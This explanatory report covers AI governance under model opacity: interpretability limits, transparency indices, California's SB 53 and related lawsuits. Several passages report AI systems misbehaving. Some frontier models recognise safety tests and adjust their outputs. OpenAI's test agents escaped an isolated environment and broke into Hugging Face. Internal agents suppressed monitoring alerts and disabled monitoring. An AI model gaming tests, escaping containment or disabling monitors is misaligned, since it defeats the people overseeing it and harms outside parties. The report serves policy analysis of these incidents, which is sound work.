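# Governing AI systems that developers and regulators cannot see into: disclosure, outside audits and government testing

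## Two kinds of illegibility and three policy responses

AI governance is the laws, company policies and public bodies through which societies try to control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it depends on information. A government that wants to restrain a dangerous system has to find out that the system is dangerous, and its main source is usually the company that built it. The company may withhold what it knows, and may also know little about the system.

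A system is *legible* to a person who can examine it well enough to judge its risks. A system may be legible to its developer but not to a regulator, or legible to nobody. The problem is most pressing for *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which laws often define by the amount of computation used to train them.

### Why developers cannot read their own models

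A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its predictions depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them. The weights start at random values. During training, the developer feeds in a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm compares this prediction with the token that followed and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This process repeats over trillions of words. Later in training, a related procedure makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that people or automatic checkers score highly.

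Engineers choose the data, the scoring and the size of the network, but they do not write the steps by which the model reaches an answer, so they cannot look those steps up in source code. A developer can print every number in its model and still be unable to say why the model refused one request and granted another. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a website for the company's research on the insides of models, says that "nobody really knows how they work internally". The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted in Computer Weekly, says that the behaviour of general-purpose models is often "difficult to predict, even for developers".

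Interpretability researchers try to recover the reasons afterwards by studying the numbers. They have had successes on a small scale. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) describes how researchers decoded a toy network, but only because they recognised a wave-like structure already known from Fourier analysis. Frontier models are many orders of magnitude larger, and nobody can count on finding familiar mathematics inside them. Two leading teams have since changed course. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced a turn at Google DeepMind from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, from a long-term agenda of fully understanding models to work that could help with safety within 18 months. Lindsey's reasons are largely practical,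 including the need to investigate misbehaviour that has already happened. Still, a regulator would be unwise to plan on having complete explanations soon.

Complete and readable explanations of AI systems may never arrive. Suzuki (2026) proved in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that four things cannot all hold at once: a complex environment, good performance in it, an explanation that people can interpret, and complete faithfulness of that explanation to what the system does. Roughly, a system that copes well with a complicated world has to be complicated itself, and an explanation short enough to follow will leave some of it out. A law therefore cannot take complete and readable explanations for granted. Partial explanations are still possible, and Suzuki recommends aiming for ones that cover whatever matters in a given use.

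Before answering or acting, current models usually write out their reasoning in a text called the *chain of thought*, which developers read for signs of trouble. This text is useful evidence, but weaker than it looks. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on lessons from policing, warns of an "illusion of explainability": a model can generate a fluent justification for any output, and most users cannot tell it from genuine reasoning. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

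Outsiders learn of such findings mainly from *system cards*, documents that developers publish with their models to describe tests, abilities and risks. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) compares what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI disclose on this point. All three report something, but Anthropic defines measures such as faithfulness (whether the written reasoning matches the real reasoning) in its own way, so readers cannot easily compare the companies' numbers.

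### What disclosure can and cannot cure

*Model opacity* is the gap between what a model does and what anyone, including its developer, can explain about it. *Company secrecy* is a developer's withholding of what it knows about its models, incidents or practices. The distinction goes back to a 2016 paper by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) adapts it to governance. Burrell found three sources of opacity in algorithms: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy among people who do not write code, and the way machine-learning algorithms work at scale. She separated them because each calls for a different remedy. A court order can end secrecy and hiring engineers can end illiteracy, though an agency without engineers may need to hire some before a court order is of much use to it. Neither remedy explains a model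 that its own developer does not understand.

Suppose a company sells hospitals a model that ranks emergency calls by urgency. In testing, its engineers notice that the model puts about three in every thousand chest-pain calls near the bottom of the queue. They write a memo, which the company files away. A new law then requires the company to publish it. Disclosure alone now lets hospitals learn about the fault and how often it occurs, so they can switch the model off or have a nurse check each chest-pain call.

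Next the regulator asks why the model makes the mistake. The company hands over the weights, the training data and the logs. Nothing is secret any more, but the model is still opaque, because nobody can find the cause. The model may give lower scores to callers who sound calm, or it may misread an abbreviation that some dispatchers type. The company retrains the model and the fault disappears from the test. Without knowing the cause, neither the company nor the regulator can tell whether the fault is gone or now affects calls that the test does not include.

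Models with open weights, which anyone can download and inspect, provide a test of this reasoning. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), certifying that a model contains no dangerous mechanism remains a largely unsolved problem even when its weights are open. If publishing a model were enough to make it understandable, outsiders should be able to do this.

Companies have several motives for secrecy. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) lists competitive advantage, intellectual property and exposure to lawsuits, for instance over copyright, along with the argument that publishing less can be better for safety, security or privacy. Some of these motives are more respectable than others, but outsiders who cannot see the withheld material have trouble telling which one applies. Secrecy also extends to models that are not on sale. In *internal deployment*, a company uses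 a model for its own work, often before releasing it or without ever releasing it, and at that stage there may be no system card.

### How much companies disclose

The most thorough measurement of company secrecy is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023. A foundation model is any large model that other products build on, a broader category than frontier models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model (such as data, labour and computing power), 30 concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern what happens after release. Seven companies filled in their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Two people scored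 every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies then had a chance to respond, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

The average score on the Index was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that the big companies want to avoid a conspicuously low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. Stanford HAI's summary of the results, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), names four topics on which the whole industry is opaque: training data, training compute, how people use the models, and the impact on society. On the 34 indicators about what goes into a model, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three points.

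The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, so the 2025 result appears to erase most of a year's progress, but the scores are hard to compare. The researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators in 2025, left only nine unchanged and made several of the others stricter. Part of the 2024 rise also came from allowing companies to submit previously unpublished information for the first time. Changes in what companies disclosed are better evidence of a real decline because they do not depend on how the index is scored. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's home page, shows that 74% of contacted companies agreed to submit a report in 2024 and 30% in 2025. Meta issued no technical report for its Llama 4 model. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, stopped disclosing its training compute and energy use, which it had disclosed the year before.

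The models in the Index date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. *Silent Updates* (2026), a newer and narrower scorecard, covers what nine providers disclose about their models after release. They averaged 44.4% of the maximum score. Rankings of this sort depend a good deal on what they measure. OpenAI came first in *Silent Updates*, but in the Index it was second from the bottom among the six companies with scores in all three editions.

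The Index also measures how much a company discloses, not how well it understands its model. A company can earn a point by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming the supplier that has it. IBM could score 95 even if nobody there can explain the model's answers, because the score reflects how much IBM tells the public about how it built and distributes the model. Open weights do not guarantee openness about anything else either. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all let people download their models, and they scored 32, 31 and 26.

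### Disclosure, audit and government testing

The simplest policy response is to make companies publish information. A law may require incident reports, system cards or a *safety framework*, in which a developer states which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. California and the European Union have passed laws requiring transparency about frontier AI risks. Disclosure depends on the developer understanding its system well enough to have something worth disclosing, and on someone outside being able to make sense of it. It costs little and directly reduces secrecy. If the developer does not understand its own system, the public learns how little the developer knows, which has some value but does not settle whether the model is safe.

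An *audit* is an outside party's check of a system or company against stated claims or standards. It doesn't assume that the company's own account is reliable, but it does assume that the company holds evidence from which a competent outsider could reach a judgement, and that there is a clear enough claim or standard to judge against. What an audit can establish depends largely on the access given to the *evaluator* (the outside body doing the work), which can range from sending the model questions to inspecting its internal workings. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, which relies on public documents, recommends that evaluators inside the companies repeat the exercise with deeper access.

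In government testing, a public body runs its own experiments on a model, sometimes before release. Testers don't need to understand the system in advance. They can simply record what it does, much as a crash laboratory can test a car without the design drawings. Testing is therefore the natural response to model opacity, but it relies instead on the assumption that a model behaves under test as it will in use. It also has an older limit, which Rost stresses: a test can show that a model has some ability, but failing to find one does not prove that the model lacks it.

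### The argument that transparency stops working

Rost disputes the assumption about behaviour under test and argues that transparency is no longer the right remedy for the most capable systems. Rost identifies six forms of opacity by comparing six arrangements for governing AI, from sentencing software in American courts to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. One of the six, the international inspection of nuclear materials, is an analogy.

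| Form of opacity | Where it comes from | Rost's example | Is disclosure enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | A company conceals what it could explain | Sentencing software under trade-secret protection | Yes |
| Complexity | Volume overwhelms the reviewers | Over 1,250 AI medical devices under one US regulator | Partly |
| Regulatory | Standards bodies turn legal norms into technical specifications | The EU's AI Act | Partly |
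| Epistemic | The field has no equivalent of physical inspection | Proposals for a nuclear-style AI inspectorate | No |
| Adversarial | The model detects the evaluation and games it | Testing at the UK AI Security Institute | No |
| Self-referential | The company designs, runs and interprets its own oversight | Voluntary commitments | No |

The case for the adversarial form rests on the claim that transparency helps an overseer because the object it reveals stays the same whether or not anyone is looking. This is true of sentencing software, but some frontier models can recognise a safety test (Rost cites accuracy approaching 80%) and adjust their outputs to it. The tester then records how the model behaves when it detects a test, while the public needs to know how it behaves the rest of the time. Even with the weights and training logs, an evaluator may be unable to work out what the model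 will do once it is in use.

The argument depends mainly on its last step, which relies on models being as opaque as they are today. Access to the weights would help a great deal if researchers could reliably detect from a model's internal activity that it had recognised a test, and the team that Lindsey describes is working on methods to inspect that activity directly. The 80% figure is also for recognising a test, which doesn't necessarily change how a model behaves. The argument therefore gives good reason to distrust a clean test result, but much weaker reason to think that deep access is pointless.

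Self-referential illegibility, in which a company writes the standard, runs the test and interprets the outcome, has a more ordinary remedy. Publishing more of the company's own conclusions adds little, because no outside body can demand an answer. A legislature can create such a body, and Rost accepts that mandatory rules could fix part of the problem.

Rost acknowledges that one person made all the ratings using their own framework, and that six cases cannot show whether oversight weakens because models become more capable or because the institutions around the most capable models are new and weak. Voluntary commitments, for example, are weak partly because companies designed them to be voluntary. Rost offers the pattern as a hypothesis and says that a highly capable system whose opacity is simply proprietary would count against it. The Transparency Index comes close to providing such a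 case, since OpenAI and Anthropic know what data they trained on and how much computing power they used but mostly do not disclose either. Rost allows that several forms of opacity can occur together, which is probably right. If so, forced disclosure could still reveal a lot about even the most capable models.

Rost observes that a regulator can order a company to shut a system down without understanding how it works inside. In judging any of these schemes, who may act on a finding therefore matters as much as who may examine the system. Laws, inquiries and testing programmes differ in nearly every detail, and the easiest way to compare them is to answer the same five questions about each.

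1. **Who gets to see?** It may be everyone, a regulator, a contractor whom the company picks, or a handful of officials with security clearances.
2. **What do they see?** A summary that the company wrote is a long way from its raw logs, and a finished product is a long way from a model in internal deployment.
3. **Who can refuse?** Access that a company grants as a favour is access that it can withdraw, perhaps just when the findings turn awkward.
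4. **Who decides what is published?** An evaluator may write a frank report and then have to accept *redaction*, the removal of information before publication, here usually at the company's request.
5. **What follows from a bad finding?** The consequence may be a fine, a delayed release or a promise to do better. It may also be nothing.

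## California's frontier AI transparency law (SB 53)

California was the first American state to pass a law aimed at frontier developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect the following January. A year earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill from the same state senator, Scott Wiener. SB 53 lets companies choose their own safety measures but requires them to publish those measures, follow them, and report certain kinds of accident to the state.

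### Which developers it covers

The law applies to *frontier developers*, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Fine-tuning and later rounds of training count towards the total. Most of the law's duties apply only to *large frontier developers*, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

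The fines also apply only to large developers. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue could train one of the world's most powerful models and have to publish only a basic notice at release. It would still have to report serious incidents to the state, but the statute sets no fine for failing to do so.

A fixed computing threshold may no longer cover the models that matter as training methods change. An earlier draft let the attorney general adjust the definition by regulation. Legislators removed that power, according to a California State Assembly committee's list of amendments, and instead told the Department of Technology to recommend changes every year. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and the legislature would have to pass a new law to adopt them.

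### What companies publish and what they file privately

Nearly everything in SB 53 refers back to its definition of *catastrophic risk*, a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human supervision; or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

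| Document | Who must produce it | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with risk summaries from large ones | At or before a model's release | The public |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
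| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | The Office of Emergency Services |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The safety framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it handles the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. The company must describe its approach to each topic, but the law doesn't prescribe one.

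The transparency report requires less disclosure than its name suggests. A smaller developer need only give its web address, contact details, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers can meet the requirement with a system card that contains this information.

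A company must publish a report only when it makes a model available to others, so a model used only internally needs no public report, however capable it is. The regular source of information about these models is a confidential summary sent to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's response to disasters. The agency must restrict the summaries to staff who need them, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The duty covers "any assessment" the company has made, so the company also decides how much there is to summarise.

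Companies also make the first decision about what to leave out of the public documents, and no official has to approve it. They may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. The main safeguard is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

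### Whistleblowers and penalties

If a company leaves something important out of its disclosures, the state may have to rely on an employee to find out. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text of the law in AGORA's database of AI laws, includes a whistleblower chapter. It forbids frontier developers to silence or punish a *covered employee* who reports either a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause for the belief and must report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or suitable colleague; the list does not include journalists. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it a monthly update.

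The law's whistleblower protection is strong for the employees it covers. Once an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. But the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who comes across a concealed test result may well not be covered. That engineer can still use California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of law. But the general law is less useful here, because a company that sets its own safety standards can do something dangerous without breaking the law.

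*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies for SB 53's whistleblower protections. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law as protecting contractors too, but the enacted definition mentions only employees.

A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for failing to publish or file a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, or departing from its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this category. The statute does not let any official delay a release or order a model offline.

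### Did the Hugging Face break-in count?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, write that the break-in did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53. The reporting duty also covers internal use, so it can apply to experimental models. Whether OpenAI had to report the break-in depends on whether it was a *critical safety incident*, which the statute defines in four clauses.

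An incident is reportable under the first clause only if somebody gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights and death or bodily injury results. The clause is narrow, because even the theft of a frontier model's weights is not reportable under it if nobody gets hurt. There are no reports of injuries from the break-in. The whistleblower chapter has its own version of this clause, which includes property damage.

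The second clause covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The break-in closely matches the type of event covered, since it was a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human supervision by agents that had evaded their developer's control. But it was too small to qualify, because the threshold is more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

The third clause covers loss of control of a frontier model, but again only if it causes death or bodily injury. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This clause would require OpenAI to report only the episodes that killed or injured someone.

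The fourth clause, which does not require an injury, is the hardest to rule out. It applies when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The behaviour must also occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Goyal and colleagues summarise this as behaviour outside an evaluation, which would rule out the break-in because it began in a cybersecurity test. But the statute excludes only behaviour in tests meant to elicit deception of the developer, and a test of hacking skill is not obviously one of them.

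OpenAI would have better arguments on the rest of the clause. Exploiting a flaw in a test environment isn't necessarily deception, and it's debatable whether an attack on one company demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. So Goyal and colleagues are probably right about the result, but a determined regulator would have had some grounds to argue otherwise.

A later episode fits the fourth clause better. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). These agents were doing the company's own work, so the exception for evaluations is unlikely to apply. Because incident reports are confidential, the public cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one.

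Under a broader definition, the 15-day deadline would still run from the developer's discovery of an incident. OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. A company with poor monitoring will therefore discover fewer incidents and have fewer to report.

The break-in became public because OpenAI chose to announce it on 21 July, but SB 53 was meant to make such information available without relying on companies' goodwill.

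### The first year

Outsiders can read the frameworks and transparency reports on companies' websites, but they know almost nothing about the incident reports and internal-use summaries that companies file privately. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes a portal the state has built for these filings, which members of the public can also use to report incidents. Neither the state nor the companies have said how many incident reports or summaries the state has received.

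The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first annual report on incidents in January 2027. As of August 2026, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its register of agency reports, listed no reports. The annual report must be anonymized and aggregated, and it covers only incidents that meet the law's definition, so it may reveal little. A low number could mean either that little went wrong or that most of what went wrong fell outside the definition.

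In February 2026, within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group made the first public accusation of a breach, alleging that OpenAI had violated the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said it had complied. According to Fortune (2026), the company explained that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own safety framework. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and no penalty under SB 53 has become public since.

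### California's suit against OpenAI

The state's largest action against a frontier developer began outside SB 53's reporting system. In August 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. At the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, which he announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court.

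Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, after assuring the public that it had strict controls. He wants a judge to order the company to change how it works and give up profits from the practices he objects to. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit singles out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI has published since the break-in.

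The caption of the complaint cites California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter to the case, because the unfair competition law covers business practices that are unlawful under other statutes. Bonta's allegations that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and made misleading statements about safety also resemble violations of SB 53. However, breaking a policy would violate SB 53 only if the policy was part of the published framework, and a misleading statement would violate it only if the statement concerned catastrophic risk or compliance with that framework.

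The older laws probably suit Bonta better. Under SB 53 he can seek a capped fine, whereas a court that finds a public nuisance can order the company to end it. The older laws also don't require him to show that the break-in was a critical safety incident.

The complaint gives an unusually detailed account of a company resisting disclosure. Bonta says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. He says it responded to his subpoenas with some public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. These are allegations, and Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. If Bonta is right, a large company can withhold information from even the state's chief law officer for a couple of months. SB 53 would not have helped him much, since it gives the state no power to inspect a developer's records or test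 its models.

### "Trust but verify" and the companies' own standards

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, is the most developed defence of SB 53's approach. It starts from the dilemma that legislators who act before they have enough evidence may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices because they hold much of the expertise, and public bodies then verify what the companies say. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which informed the law.

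Three contributors to the Carnegie report have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen, also a writer, has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' filings. The report discloses all three moves and says each man finished his work on it beforehand. Its argument has to be judged on its merits, but the moves are relevant because the report proposes to trust companies that two of its contributors later joined.

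SB 53 relies far more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say. The Office of Emergency Services can review the incident reports it receives, but it can't send anyone to check them. Outside evaluation is optional, since a company that used no evaluators could apparently comply by saying so. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs better ways to evaluate models and fuller information about serious incidents, and they call SB 53 a first step.

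Critics object that companies write the standards by which the state will judge them. A California State Assembly committee analyzing an earlier draft wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for companies' safety plans. This gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because the attorney general can more easily enforce a precise promise than one whose meaning the company can dispute. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was partly about what a company's framework meant. A company may also loosen its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

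Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) graded SB 53 against ten principles, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. The legislature did not set out to meet these principles, so the grades are weaker evidence than the law's record in practice. Still, the analysis raises the right question: whether disclosure is an adequate response to catastrophic risk.

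Supporters answer that detailed rules would go out of date too quickly. John Bailey takes this view in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point. Brookings, another think tank, also describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later regulation. The argument has some merit. Before SB 53, no law of this kind penalized a company for abandoning a voluntary safety commitment, and now the company must at least publish the change and justify it.

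The first year does not fully support the critics' objection, either. SB 53's clearest failure was that it probably didn't require a report of the Hugging Face break-in, and the legislature itself wrote the definition of a reportable incident. Legislators had narrowed the bill late in the process, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Companies therefore also influenced the parts of the law that they did not write.

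In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to expand the safeguards in SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Wiener, the law's author, said it had been a mistake to leave out incidents such as rogue AI hacks (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

In November Newsom's administration recommended going much further. Under the proposals, announced in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state rather than the companies would set baseline standards. Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment, and companies would have to report more kinds of incident. The state could order an emergency shutdown and limit *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its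 own successor without human input. Newsom has already signed two narrower measures on outside checking. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors.

### New York and Washington

New York's counterpart is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents, but it gives them 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. Both laws cap fines for a first violation at $1 million, but New York allows up to $3 million for later violations. New York's law also creates an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator. The office could matter more than the shorter deadline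 if it hires people who can question what companies file, because the deadline helps only with incidents that meet the law's definition. Illinois has since passed its own law, which adds an audit requirement.

Congress can override all of these state laws, a power called *federal pre-emption*. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. The Office of Emergency Services may let companies meet their incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least as strict.

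Congress considered a much broader override in 2025, when a budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. In December 2025, President Trump directed the Justice Department by executive order to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so this approach depends on winning lawsuits or persuading Congress to act.

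The White House has shown little interest in replacing the state laws with strict federal rules. In October, KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) described investors and founders in San Francisco welcoming its hands-off approach. SB 53 was still in force in November, when California proposed to extend it. Besides pre-emption, laws of this kind face another legal threat, because a company can argue that forced disclosure violates the Constitution, as xAI has done over a different California law.

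## xAI's lawsuit over California's training-data disclosure law

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the chatbot Grok, sued Attorney General Rob Bonta over the law on 29 December 2025, three days before the requirement took effect. It argues that the law takes its trade secrets without payment, forces it to speak, and is too vague to follow. xAI has lost at a preliminary stage, and its appeal is pending.

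### What AB 2013 requires

AB 2013 covers many more companies than SB 53 because it has no size threshold. It applies to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system (one that produces text, images or similar content) and offers it to Californians, even free of charge. It covers systems released as far back as January 2022. It exempts systems used only for security or for operating aircraft, and defence systems available only to a federal body.

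The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a long extract from the court's ruling on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, lists the 12 topics the summary must address. The developer must say where the datasets came from or who owns them, what kinds of data they contain, roughly how many data points they hold, and how they serve the system's purpose. It must also say whether it bought or licensed the data, how it cleaned them, and when it collected and first used them. The remaining topics are whether the data include copyrighted material, personal information or aggregate consumer information, and whether the developer used synthetic (computer-generated) data.

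The summaries published so far give little detail. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI lists broad sources such as public material, partnerships and users, and says it began collecting data around 2018. xAI also names only broad groups, so an illustrator cannot tell from its summary whether Grok trained on one of her drawings.

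AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. It would likely be enforced through California's unfair competition law, which Bonta also used against OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in.

### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. xAI argues in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has tried to keep secret. The company says rivals could acquire the same data if it named its sources. Publication would destroy the secret, and California offers no compensation for it.

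The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given health and safety data to the Environmental Protection Agency to sell pesticides, and it objected when a change in the law allowed the agency to disclose them. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, but that whether disclosure was a taking depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. Federal law guaranteed the confidentiality of trade secrets between 1972 and 1978, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. Disclosing data submitted after 1978 was not a taking, because the law then allowed disclosure and Monsanto knew this when it applied. Disclosing data from before 1972 was not a taking either, because Monsanto had no guarantee of confidentiality at the time.

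Both sides can find support in *Monsanto*. xAI began developing its models in early 2023, before legislators introduced AB 2013, and says it relied on state and federal trade-secret law. But California never promised xAI confidentiality the way Congress promised it to Monsanto, and xAI released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, after the governor had signed AB 2013. xAI's best reply is probably that Monsanto received a valuable licence in exchange for its data, whereas nobody needs a licence to offer a chatbot. xAI also cites *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette makers' ingredient lists.

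California replies that AB 2013 asks only for high-level descriptions, and that xAI has not identified any secret it would have to reveal. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court in Los Angeles refused to grant a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against xAI while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that he found the takings claim too abstract, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". It is hard for a company to describe a secret well enough to convince a judge without giving it away, but courts can let companies file such details under seal.

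### Compelled speech

The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, which extends to statements of fact. Courts judge laws that force companies to speak by one of three tests, and the choice of test often decides the case.

| Test | What the state must show | Where it usually applies |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, and a law narrowly tailored to it | Forced speech on matters other than commerce |
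| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* (1980) | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary | Commercial speech |
| The *Zauderer* test (1985) | A reasonable connection to a legitimate interest, without undue burden | Factual, uncontroversial information about what a company sells |

In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, an Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this because the information was factual and concerned the terms of his own service.

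The Court refused to extend this lenient test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, including ones that opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. The lenient test did not apply because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and its subject was controversial. xAI cites *NIFLA* as a case that applied strict scrutiny, but the Court did not need to go that far because it found that the notice probably failed even intermediate scrutiny, a less strict test.

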